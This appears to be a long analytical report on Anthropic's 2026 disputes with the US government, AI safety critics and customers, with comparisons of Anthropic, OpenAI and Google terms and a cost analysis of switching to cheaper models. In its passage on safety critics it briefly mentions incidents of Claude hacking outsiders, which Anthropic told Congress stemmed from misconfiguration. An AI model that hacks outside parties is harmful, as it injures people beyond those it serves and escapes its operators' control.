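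### Anthropic's campaign for AI laws

Axios reported that Anthropic had proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration to screen advanced AI models before release. In its June statement, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that was fair, clear and based on technical facts. The order of 12 June came about a day after Jassy's call and contained no detailed explanation of the threat. Anthropic and the administration therefore disagreed mainly about how the government should decide to block a model.

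They disagreed more about state AI laws, which Anthropic supported and David Sacks had argued against while in government. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the one that became law, when doing so was "politically perilous" for the company. Federal screening had no settled rules in early July, when people involved told Axios that a framework for approving future models still needed a lot of work.

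Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, annoyed some of its allies, partly because it would override state laws. According to Mowshowitz, the safety advocate Nathan Calvin also thought it would make it enormously difficult for the executive branch to block an AI company's models. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's call for a regulator that can stop unsafe releases. But Anthropic had just lost its two best models for nearly three weeks because of an order that came with a few hours' warning, so it had an obvious reason to want legal protection from another. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the draft better.

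### Principle or conduct

The Pentagon dispute is the best example of Anthropic holding to a principle despite a penalty, which it knew about in advance and could have avoided by accepting one clause. Its manner doesn't seem to have been the main problem, at least in private. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that he was proposing the limits "with tremendous respect and deference" for its expertise. Any other company that insisted on the same two limits would probably have received the same ultimatum.

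The appeals court's ruling against Anthropic supports this reading more than Lin's ruling in the company's favor does, because it implies that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing a contract term. If Lin is right, Hegseth was angry at least partly about the company's public criticism, so Anthropic's manner also mattered. She found that the Constitution protected the criticism, but it still made an agreement harder to reach. Amodei published a long essay on surveillance and autonomous weapons in January and gave the New York Times an interview on the subject in February, while the two sides were still exchanging drafts.

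Poor communication also did some damage. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation, but Michael still cited the episode in his memo. In Anthropic's best-known outburst, Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's new deal with the Pentagon was "safety theater". This can't have caused the designation, because The Information published it only on 4 March, after Hegseth had signed.

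The June shutdown had more to do with Anthropic's conduct. Its principles didn't prevent it from pausing Fable for a few days or fixing the flaw, and it eventually did fix the flaw. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a person familiar with the administration's thinking recalled Anthropic's first response as "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue." After the shutdown, the company published a post dismissing Amazon's report and enlisted an expert officials considered a "radical Democrat". One official complained that colleagues who had argued for giving Anthropic another chance were now having doubts.

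Most of these accounts come from unnamed officials, who needed to justify a drastic order. A person close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic had also told the government about the release several times beforehand, and says it received explicit approval. The officials communicated poorly too, demanding a shutdown within 90 minutes without explaining the threat. Anthropic was probably right that the flaw was minor, but insisting on this did not help it, while the patient technical work in Washington did.

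Anthropic's support for state laws resembles the Pentagon dispute, since the company could have had an easier relationship with the White House by keeping quiet. The leaked draft bill is more like the shutdown, because it upset people who had wanted to support Anthropic. The open-weight letter has elements of both. Anthropic had a real disagreement with the letter, but OpenAI shared some of Anthropic's concerns and signed anyway. Axios described Anthropic as more willing than OpenAI to be openly confrontational, even when the two companies' views or interests are similar.

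### Support from the rest of the industry

Despite these disputes, many people at rival companies shared Anthropic's main worry, that AI is advancing faster than anyone can safely control. On 28 July, the day the Journal published its article, Anthropic and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI development. According to Axios, the employees came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other rivals. They signed as individuals, so the petition doesn't show that their employers agreed, and it didn't address Claude's prices or open weights.

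Anthropic's rivals also took its side against the Pentagon. A March Financial Times article, reprinted in Spanish by the Argentine newspaper El Cronista, reported that Microsoft and trade groups representing Apple, Meta, Amazon, Google and OpenAI had written to Trump or filed court briefs supporting the company. OpenAI said separately that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. It lists one brief supporting the Pentagon, from Thayer.

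This support rested largely on the principle that the government should not punish a supplier for saying no. Alec Stapp, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that signed one of the briefs, said the industry had to draw a line before the same thing happened to other companies. He also said people in technology still disagreed a great deal about who should control AI in weapons and surveillance. A minority backed the Pentagon outright. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, thought it should have been even tougher, and partners at Andreessen Horowitz criticised Amodei for trying to dictate terms to an elected government.

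The legal support continued after the summer's quarrels. A week after the September ruling, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) called it troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). By then Anthropic had also repaired some of its relations in Washington. According to a Wallstreetcn headline, the commerce secretary said in early September that the company had resolved its differences with the government, although the Pentagon kept the label.

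Anthropic says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business and hurt its reputation. But in April, Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reported that the standoff had also won over Trump's critics and AI safety advocates, and had helped Claude briefly reach the top of the US App Store.

### The break with parts of the AI safety movement

Many of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and for most of its history the company counted people there among its closest allies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by November some prominent figures in that community had come to see it as a threat. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knew thought it was the company most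 likely "to get everyone killed".

On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters in San Francisco. They demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones autonomously. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety concerns.

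Calvin had listed criticisms of the company in October, and Mowshowitz reproduced the list. It includes Anthropic's heavy spending on computing to speed up its own AI research, and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Anthropic had also revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models, and dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about those risks. Calvin also criticised a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Anthropic later backed away from the letter.

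In a long reply, Amodei defended what he calls a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build AI responsibly and so raises standards across the industry. He said this works far better if the company is at the frontier. He thought the changes to the policy gave Anthropic flexibility it needed, and agreed that it had made mistakes, including the letter to Congress. He also listed decisions that had cost the company money, such as its strict biology safeguards, the delay of Mythos, the clash with the Pentagon and its refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz accepted that these decisions were costly, but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

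Calvin and Adler think Anthropic is abandoning its principles, or that building ever stronger models was never a safe way to act on them. Neither reading of Anthropic's isolation fits this dispute well, because they aren't asking the company to give up its principles or to be more polite. Amodei's list is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic no longer makes sacrifices for safety, but a weaker one to the protesters, because a company can make many such sacrifices and still speed up the research they want stopped.

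It's hard to tell how far the split goes. Adler was describing the researchers he knows, and a hundred protesters is a small crowd for San Francisco. Amodei took Calvin's criticism seriously enough to answer it himself, less than a month before the share sale, and to thank him for it.

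## Whether the complaint is about Anthropic or about every frontier AI company

Anthropic's critics disagree about how much of the problem is specific to Anthropic. Some think it treated customers worse than its rivals did, by misleading Figma or hiding the limits in Fable 5. Others think any company that sells a frontier model will end up competing with its customers. Ashish Nagar, chief executive of the software company LevelAI, took the second view that summer, saying the industry was learning that "model providers are competitors, not utilities".

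Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, had made a similar point a year earlier. When a reporter asked how the company thought about competing with its API customers, he called it a "delicate question for all of the labs", according to *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026). Moving to OpenAI or Google would help customers only if the problem is specific to Anthropic.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on four questions

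The OpenAI contract terms below date from May 2025. Google's terms on data and rival models are those it published in 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products that compete with API customers | Claude Code, Claude Cowork, Claude Design, legal and finance tools | Codex, and companies it has bought in coding, personal finance and health | Gemini Code Assist, Stitch, a Gemini agent for office work, Gemini inside Gmail and Search |
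| Notice to customers and partners | No longer always warns them of competing launches, according to The Information | Contract promises notice of reduced functions, not of competing launches | Little public evidence either way |
| Default storage of API requests | 30 days for Fable and Mythos | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 55 days for the Gemini API |
| Zero data retention | With approval, but only as a temporary exception for Fable | With approval, including for its most advanced models | With approval, through Google Cloud |
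| Limits on building rival models | Contract ban, plus classifiers that block some requests | Contract ban | Contract ban |

### Competing products

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell applications to the same people their API customers sell to. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) wrote that OpenAI was on a spree of buying application developers and that Google had already put Gemini into Search, Gmail, Maps and YouTube. Google may be the hardest of the three to compete with. A startup that sells an AI email assistant has to persuade people to install it, while Google can switch one on for everybody who uses Gmail.

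OpenAI also invests in some of its customers. Its Startup Fund backed Harvey, the legal AI company, and led an early $8 million funding round for the maker of Cursor. As Ramzanali and Rajan noted, the stake in Harvey gives OpenAI a reason to favour it over other legal startups that buy the same models. OpenAI would therefore not be a neutral supplier for Anthropic's rivals in legal software.

The coding startup Windsurf had dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the spring and summer of 2025. OpenAI negotiated to buy it for $3 billion. Anthropic then cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude. When OpenAI's purchase fell through, Google paid $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's chief executive and other key staff and to license its technology, and another startup bought what was left. Anthropic's part was the most hostile, but within about three months Windsurf, an independent competitor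 of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist, had lost its leaders to Google.

Anthropic is in a similar position with its own suppliers. It rents computing from Amazon and Google, which have invested in it and sell models that compete with Claude. Ramzanali and Rajan cited a Federal Trade Commission investigation that found a large cloud company had given a startup lower priority for scarce chips in order to serve an AI developer it had partnered with. Suppliers throughout the AI industry commonly compete with their customers.

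How much a software company minds people using its product through a chatbot depends partly on what it sells. The Information's *Why Salesforce and Figma Are Placing Opposing Bets* reported that Salesforce seemed unafraid of a future in which people reach its software and databases through a chatbot such as Claude, while Figma wanted people to keep coming to Figma. Salesforce can still charge for the customer records that a chatbot reads. Figma earns money from people working on its canvas, so it would have the same worry about ChatGPT or Gemini.

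### Notice and cut-offs

OpenAI's services agreement requires the company to notify business customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do. Customers then have five business days to decide whether to end the contract. Price changes take effect 14 days after OpenAI posts them. Neither clause requires OpenAI to tell application builders that it is about to launch a competing product.

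Anthropic was therefore not breaking an industry rule when it stopped warning customers about every launch. Its treatment of Figma was different if The Information's sources are right about what Anthropic told its partners, because a company that shares a product plan with a partner and then changes it has more of a duty to say so than one that keeps its plans secret, as most do. No partner of OpenAI or Google has a similarly well-documented complaint about a launch, so on present evidence this complaint is specific to Anthropic.

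Anthropic and OpenAI are more alike in cutting off customers. Anthropic stopped supplying Windsurf because OpenAI planned to buy it. OpenAI later said it would stop supplying Cursor because of its sale to Elon Musk's SpaceX, while Anthropic kept supplying it.

### Stored data

The two companies' defaults were nearly the same. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs from its API, which may contain customers' requests and answers, for up to 30 days unless the law or a risk of harm requires longer. Either company would store a small startup's text for about a month if the startup had no special arrangement, and in 2025 Google would perhaps have stored it for longer.

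From 9 June, Anthropic customers who already had zero data retention had to give it up to use Fable 5. OpenAI, by contrast, announced on 19 August that it expected to be able to serve its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data. It was testing a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across related requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal.

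This weakened Anthropic's case for its rule, because a competitor with similar models now thought it could catch attacks spread over many requests without retaining their text. But in August OpenAI was still testing its system and had no record of stopping attacks with it. In *Our commitment to zero data retention*, OpenAI said it planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical paper in September. It also kept one exception to zero retention, for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse, which it retains for manual review.

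Anthropic's plan to let customers hold the stored data themselves became public the day after OpenAI's announcement. Competition probably affected the timing, though Anthropic must have begun work on the plan well before. The complaint about retention was specific to Anthropic that summer. By December it applied mainly to companies too small to qualify for an exception, and those companies would also need OpenAI's approval for zero retention.

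### Limits on building rival models

OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers to use model output "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services", with some exceptions, and its *Business terms* contain nearly the same ban. Google's terms for the Gemini API also barred customers from using it to develop competing models. Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic uses its best model for research it forbids to others. That objection therefore applies, at least on paper, to OpenAI and Google too.

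Anthropic's clause is broader because it covers any competing product or service. Suppose a startup builds a coding assistant on a laboratory's model. Under OpenAI's wording, the startup may sell the assistant even though it competes with Codex, but it may not train its own coding model on the model's answers. Under Anthropic's wording, read literally, it would need Anthropic's approval to sell the assistant. Anthropic doesn't enforce the clause this way, but an application builder's lawyer would still have good reason to prefer OpenAI's version.

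The companies differ more in how they enforce the bans. A contract doesn't change the model's answers, so the supplier has to find violators and act against them. In June Anthropic went further and secretly gave some developers worse answers. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Google has done this, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it. They know about Anthropic's limits only because Anthropic disclosed them, so the comparison may be a little unfair to Anthropic, which was more open.

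### Discounts

Anthropic and OpenAI also bargain differently with large customers, who commit to spending millions of dollars a year in return for a discount. *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, a report by The Information summarised by Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*, is based on managers at three software companies that buy from both. According to the report, Anthropic ends the discount once a customer reaches the usage limit in its contract, and the customer has to negotiate a new agreement or pay more, while OpenAI is more flexible.

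A customer who goes from a 20% discount to the full price pays 25% more for each further token. The increase hurts most when a product is growing quickly, because the builder reaches its limit early and then pays more for every new user. This pricing supports the view that Anthropic is a harder supplier to deal with.

But Anthropic's hard line may reflect strong demand more than the company's character. A company whose customers keep buying at full price has less reason to offer discounts than one trying to win customers back. Ramzanali and Rajan cite figures from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that put Anthropic's share of business spending on model APIs at 40% in 2025, ahead of OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. OpenAI had about half of the market at the end of 2023 and might well have taken a harder line if it had kept that lead.

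### The comparison with Microsoft and Google

Critics who think the problem is structural often compare AI labs to older technology companies. The Decoder wrote that Microsoft and Google had used their platforms to favour their own applications and squeeze out partners, and that both "were later found to be illegal monopolies". That is true, but American courts did not rule against everything these companies did to the businesses that depended on them.

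In the 1990s, Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90% of Intel-compatible personal computers. Netscape sold a web browser that ran on Windows, and Microsoft feared that programs built for browsers would make the operating system matter less. It made its own browser and included it in Windows at no extra charge. Computer makers had no practical alternative to Windows, and Microsoft used its contracts with them to stop them from removing its browser or promoting Netscape's. In 2001, a federal appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, but overturned an order to split the company in two.

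The application builders' complaint more closely resembles a lesser-known case, Novell's lawsuit against Microsoft. In 1994 Microsoft gave outside developers technical information about Windows 95, then withdrew support for some of the features they were building on. Novell, which owned the word processor WordPerfect, said this delayed its new version and helped Microsoft Word outcompete it. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft, because American law rarely requires even a monopolist to help its competitors. A builder that lost access to Claude, or learned of a rival product too late, would face the same legal difficulty, and Anthropic is much less dominant than Microsoft was.

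Comparison shopping sites depended on Google's search engine for visitors. Google put its own shopping results at the top of the page and pushed the rival sites far down. The European Commission fined it €2.42 billion in 2017, and the EU's courts upheld the decision in 2021 and 2024. In the United States, a judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a search monopoly, chiefly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. He had dismissed a claim about its treatment of specialised search sites in 2023.

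Like these companies, the laboratories have both the motive and the means to favour their own products. European law is better suited to such cases, because the Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from favouring their own services. But according to Ramzanali and Wheeler, the European Commission recently decided not to extend the act to generative AI. Ramzanali and Wheeler want a neutrality rule for every provider of frontier models, which would ban unjust differences in price, speed and quality between customers, including the provider's own products. They do not object to the laboratories building applications, and their rule would apply equally to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

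Anthropic's customers can leave more easily than Windows users could, so the comparison fails on this point. Someone who gave up Windows in 1998 had to replace most of their software. An application builder can send its requests to another lab's API after rewriting some instructions and testing the results. Windsurf already let users choose among more than 20 models. In October, Parekh reported that OpenAI's discounts had drawn business from Anthropic at large customers such as Replit and Rippling.

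AI companies also face more competitors than Windows ever did. Meta released a closed frontier model in October and published the weights of a smaller one three days later, according to Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*. No lab has a market share close to the one Microsoft once had, and OpenAI's share of API spending fell from about half to 27% in two years, which suggests that an early lead is hard to keep.

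Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a leading company can do lasting damage even if the lead keeps changing hands. They describe a "serial monopoly", in which each company has great power for the few months when its model is the best. A startup can lose its customers in that time, and some Windsurf users did leave for competitors after the cut-off. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, forecast that the industry would become less competitive because the cost of developing AI favours large companies. These are good reasons to watch the market, but in late 2026 a builder that fell out with one laboratory could still buy a frontier model from another, whereas Novell had no alternative to Windows.

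### Startups' reaction to the pledges to slow down

In September some startups became worried about Anthropic and OpenAI for the same reason. On Saturday 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers needed to build stronger models more slowly. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all supported him by that evening.

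The Information then reported that the pledges had alarmed some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's startup customers. In *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, Hornstein also wrote that the comments had made more people outside Silicon Valley and Washington alert to the risks of AI.

Startups have reason to be nervous about a slowdown, since many of them design products for models that don't exist yet. If an agent completes 60% of its users' tasks and the company needs 80% before anyone will pay for it, a six-month delay in the next model means six more months of paying salaries without revenue. Startups may also fear that a lab will slow its public releases but keep using stronger models in its own products. The investor Martin Casado predicted something close to this in April, and OpenAI's customers have as much reason to fear it as Anthropic's.

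Smaller AI developers have a different worry. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported critics' argument that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others were trying to catch up. But if only the leaders slow down, their competitors gain on them. The leaders' position becomes safer if a law holds everyone to the same pace, or if new safety requirements cost small developers more than they can afford.

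David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote, "If you don't, we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". This test is a little too simple, since a company might sincerely want to slow down but not be willing to do so alone. Amodei also thought American companies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed. Still, Sacks was now directing the charge he had made against Anthropic in 2025 at OpenAI as well.

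The Information's account shows that founders' unease extended to OpenAI within two months of the Journal's article. However, it concerns only some startups, and founders can worry about a supplier's plans without thinking it dishonest. Anthropic had a large part in this too, because Amodei's essay came first and the others endorsed it.

### Which complaints a change of supplier would solve

A customer who left Anthropic for OpenAI in the summer of 2026 would have avoided the limits on AI development in Fable 5. From August, a bank or law firm that OpenAI approved could also expect better data terms there. These complaints were about Anthropic's own decisions, and Anthropic changed both policies within months, which suggests that it had gone further than its position as a frontier laboratory required. Figma's complaint about candour was also about Anthropic's own conduct, although the evidence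 for it is thinner.

A customer that switched from Anthropic to OpenAI or Google would still be buying from a competitor. OpenAI sells Codex, invests in some application builders and buys others, does not promise to warn customers before launching a rival product, and forbids them to train competing models on its answers. Google does most of this as well. On these points Anthropic differed mainly in being the most visible, because it had the largest share of API spending and launched new tools almost every month.

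The complaint about open-weight models is partly about Anthropic and partly about other frontier AI companies. Anthropic was the only major lab that refused to sign the industry's letter, but OpenAI shared some of Anthropic's concerns. A founder who objects to depending on any closed lab would gain little by switching to another, and has more reason to look at models that a company can run itself.

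## What a company saves by switching to a cheaper model

In July 2026, a company could buy output tokens from a Chinese open-weight model for less than 2% of Anthropic's price for Fable 5. Switching would rarely save close to 98%, because cheaper models tend to fail more often, some use far more tokens, and someone may have to check the work whichever model did it. Many companies were still tempted to switch because their AI bills had grown quickly.

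### Why Claude bills rose

Anthropic's prices per token had fallen. When it released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it charged $5 per million tokens sent and $25 per million received, a third of the price of Opus 4, The Decoder reported. Bills rose anyway, largely because companies used many more tokens. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reported that use at Harvey, the legal AI company, had risen twentyfold in 2026. Even at a tenth of the price per token, that increase would double the bill. State of AI's *Tokens Got 75% Cheaper. Companies Blew Their AI Budgets Anyway* (2026) noted that switching changes the cost of each call to a model but not the number of calls.

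Anthropic's flat subscriptions had let heavy users consume far more computing than they paid for. In April, Axios (2026) reported that the company was pushing business clients towards usage-based pricing. By September, both Anthropic and OpenAI were charging large companies for usage on top of a base subscription, according to Constantin.

Telnyx, which builds infrastructure for AI agents, ran 1,000 agents on a top Anthropic model under a $200-per-employee subscription until Anthropic stopped allowing third-party operating systems on subscriptions. Its chief executive, David Casem, told the Wall Street Journal that paying by use would have cost "like 100 grand per day", according to The Next Web's *A million words costs $50 from Anthropic and 87 cents from DeepSeek*. That is about $100 a day for each agent. Anthropic was presumably losing a lot of money on customers like Telnyx, but Telnyx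 faced a sudden, huge increase in costs even though the price of a token hadn't changed.

A less visible change affected customers who already paid by use. Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with Opus 4.7 in the spring. It produces about 30% more tokens for the same text, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Opus 4.7 had the same price per token as Opus 4.6, so text that had cost $1 to process would cost about $1.30. Willison tested one long set of instructions and got 46% more tokens, above the 0–35% that Anthropic had estimated at launch. One text doesn't disprove an average, but it shows that some customers would pay more than Anthropic estimated.

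Anthropic also withdrew Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 from its own service, though some cloud platforms kept them. Tim Leehealey, co-founder of Strike48, said price increases on older models cost his firm $30,000 a day for a period. Anthropic's published prices don't show such increases for these three models. The discounted batch prices it listed for them in autumn 2025 were the same a year later. A customer who had to move from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.7 would have paid less than half as much for the same text, even with the new tokenizer.

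In autumn 2025, Anthropic's Haiku 3 cost $0.25 per million tokens sent and $1.25 per million received. *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), Anthropic's price list of 31 August, did not include Haiku 3, and the cheapest model on it was Haiku 4.5, at four times the price. Leehealey did not say which models his firm had used. The firm may have been forced to move from a discontinued model to a more expensive one, lost a discount, or used more tokens. His figure could therefore be right even if Anthropic did not raise the published price of any model.

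### Prices and test scores in July 2026

Artificial Analysis, which independently tests AI models, combines several tests into an Intelligence Index and records how much each model costs to run on them. The cost per task is more useful than the price per token because it reflects how many tokens a model needs. The scores and costs below come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and the company's other July reports. The cost for Opus 5 is calculated from the figure in *Opus 5* (2026), which reports that the model cost 26% less per task than Fable 5.

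| Model | Price per million tokens received | Intelligence Index | Cost per test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $25 | 61 | about $2.04 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | 60 | $2.75 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | $15 | 57 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | 56 | $1.80 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | $4.40 | 51 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.87 | 44 | $0.04 |

Kimi K3 was about as capable as Opus 4.8 on these tests at roughly half the cost. A company that could accept a lower score could save much more. The Decoder reported that on a set of business strategy and operations tasks, Fable 5 scored 12 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro but cost $3.48 per task, compared with $0.03.

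K3's cost advantage disappeared on longer work. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a private test in which models work through large collections of files to produce spreadsheets, presentations and similar documents. K3 met 51% of the marking criteria, second only to Fable 5 with 56%. But it cost $10.57 per task, more than Opus 4.8, even though Moonshot charged 40% less per token than Anthropic did for Opus 4.8. K3 took 83 turns per task, compared with 67 for Fable 5, and needed nearly an hour, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5.

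### Prices and test scores now

Both companies have since cut their prices. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received, and Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, according to Anthropic. Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, costs $2 and $10, the same as Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet 5.5.

Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gave Moonshot's model a score of 55 in October, fourth among all the models tested, and put its cost at $2.11 per task. Opus 5.5 cost 2.8 times as much, according to 송 (2026) in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*, which works out to about $5.90. K3.1 Pro also scored two points more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At launch it was available only through Moonshot's service, but Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the company had promised to release the weights on 4 November.

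Artificial Analysis changed its tests between July, when K3 scored 57, and October, so the October score does not mean that K3.1 Pro is weaker than K3. It has changed the tests again since, so K3.1 Pro now scores 46 in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*. Costs per task also change with the tests, so only scores and costs from the same version of the tests are comparable.

Customers can also cut their bills without leaving Anthropic. Anthropic estimates that typical work costs 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. Customers can also have a model put less effort into a task. In September, Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 scored 66 at its highest effort setting, for $3.76 per task, and 65 at the next setting down, for $2.72, or 28% less. A fair estimate of the savings from switching should compare the new model with the cheapest Claude set-up that does the job, rather than with last summer's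 bill.

### The cost of a finished task

A company pays for failed attempts too. If a model succeeds at a task with probability s and the attempts are independent, a company that keeps trying until it gets a good result will need 1/s attempts on average. Each attempt costs c for the model and r for checking the result, so the expected cost of a finished task is (c + r) / s.

Anthropic gives an example of a one-hour coding session in which Opus 5.5 reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000, which costs 50 cents. The same number of tokens from K3.1 Pro would cost 25 cents at Moonshot's prices. K3.1 Pro tends to use more tokens, but the comparison isn't unfair to Claude, because K3.1 Pro cost less than half as much as Opus 5.5 in the October tests.

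Suppose Opus 5.5 succeeds 80% of the time and K3.1 Pro 70%, and an engineer who costs $60 an hour checks the results. The token prices are real, but the success rates are made up for this example.

| How the company checks each attempt | r | Opus 5.5, per finished task | K3.1 Pro, per finished task | Success rate at which K3.1 Pro breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic test, at negligible cost | $0 | $0.63 | $0.36 | 40% |
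| Engineer, one minute | $1 | $1.88 | $1.79 | 67% |
| Engineer, five minutes | $5 | $6.88 | $7.50 | 76% |
| Engineer, half an hour | $30 | $38.13 | $43.21 | 79% |

With an automatic test, K3.1 Pro could fail more than half the time and still be cheaper than Opus 5.5. If someone spends five minutes checking each attempt, the saving disappears once K3.1 Pro's success rate falls below 76%, only four points below Opus 5.5's. The cheaper model saves money when the ratio of its success rate to the other model's is greater than the ratio of their costs per attempt (c + r). As checking gets more expensive, the costs per attempt become proportionally closer until they are almost equal, and the company should choose the model that fails less.

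This helps explain why companies move simple, repetitive work first. A program can check whether a model has put an email in one of five categories or produced code that passes a test, but a lawyer has to read a contract summary to check it.

The formula can underestimate the cost of using weaker models. If a model fails because a task is too hard for it, it will probably fail again, so retries will cost more than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that the check catches every mistake. K3's hallucination rate was 51% in Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, up from 39% for the previous Kimi model. One invented court case that a reviewer missed could cost a law firm more than the firm saved on tokens all year.

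Sometimes a cheaper Claude model is the best choice. In a coding test reported in *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 succeeded 70% of the time at $8.23 per attempt, and Fable 5 succeeded 70.5% of the time at $17.32. If checking the results were free, each successful task would cost $11.76 with Opus 5 and $24.57 with Fable 5. Fable 5's slightly higher success rate would save money only if checking cost more than $1,200 per attempt.

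### Hosting, migration and rules on Chinese models

A company that wants to run an open-weight model itself needs a lot of hardware. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. That is too much for the memory of a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. At K3's July prices, the coding session above would cost 37.5 cents through Moonshot's API. If a company rented two such servers for $60,000 a month instead, it would need to run 160,000 of these sessions a month to break even. It would also pay for the servers when they were idle, such as at night and at weekends. GLM-5.2 is about a quarter of the size and much easier to host.

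Most companies would find it simpler to rent the model from a hosting firm. But hosts may run the same model with different settings or compression, which can affect its accuracy. In August, Artificial Analysis launched an index of how much of a model's accuracy each host preserves. In late July, the main AI services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google did not offer the leading Chinese open-weight models, according to The Next Web. Many customers would therefore have needed to find a new supplier and review its security. Using Moonshot's own API avoids the differences between hosts, but it means sending the company's documents to a Chinese developer.

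Moving existing work to another model also costs money. Engineers write instructions to suit one model, connect it to the company's tools and build tests around its typical mistakes. Axios' *CEOs go bargain hunting for AI* (2026) noted that companies can find it hard to leave a platform after setting up tasks on it, even when the bills are painful. If the move costs $30,000 in engineers' time and saves 27 cents per task, as in the automatic-test example, a company with 100,000 tasks a month recovers the money in just over a month. A company with 5,000 tasks a month needs almost two years, by which time both models will be out of date.

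American users of Chinese models also run a political risk. The Next Web reported that Congress was investigating Airbnb and Cursor over their use of such models. Igor Marchal of the research firm Gartner warned that a company that publicly says it uses a Chinese model invites suspicion at best, and may lose sales because customers' purchasing departments object. The threat of US sanctions over Kimi K3 also meant that a company might spend months moving to a model and then have to replace it. Downloaded weights would keep working, but a bank or government contractor could hardly keep using them against the rules.

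### Routing

A company can use several models, with a program called a router sending each request to the cheapest one likely to handle it. The router may follow fixed rules, such as sending all translations to one model, or use a small model to estimate how hard each request is. Factory, a startup that makes coding agents, sells access to several companies' models through its own router. Its chief executive, Matan Grinberg, told Axios in May, "There are many tasks you don't need [Claude's] Opus for."

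Suppose four-fifths of a company's requests are easy, and every request uses as many tokens as the coding session. If K3.1 Pro handles the easy requests and Opus 5.5 the rest, the average request costs 30 cents instead of 50. If Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest model, can handle the easy requests instead, the average falls to 11 cents, and the company doesn't have to review a new supplier. An Anthropic executive made a similar argument to the Journal that summer, saying customers could choose between intelligence and price within Anthropic's own range of models.

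The saving depends on the router recognising hard requests. If it sends a hard request to the weak model, the company pays for the failed attempt, the check and then the strong model. Harvey tried another method. It trained a version of GLM-5.2 that could call Fable 5 when a task looked difficult. This works only if the cheaper model can identify the tasks that are too hard for it.

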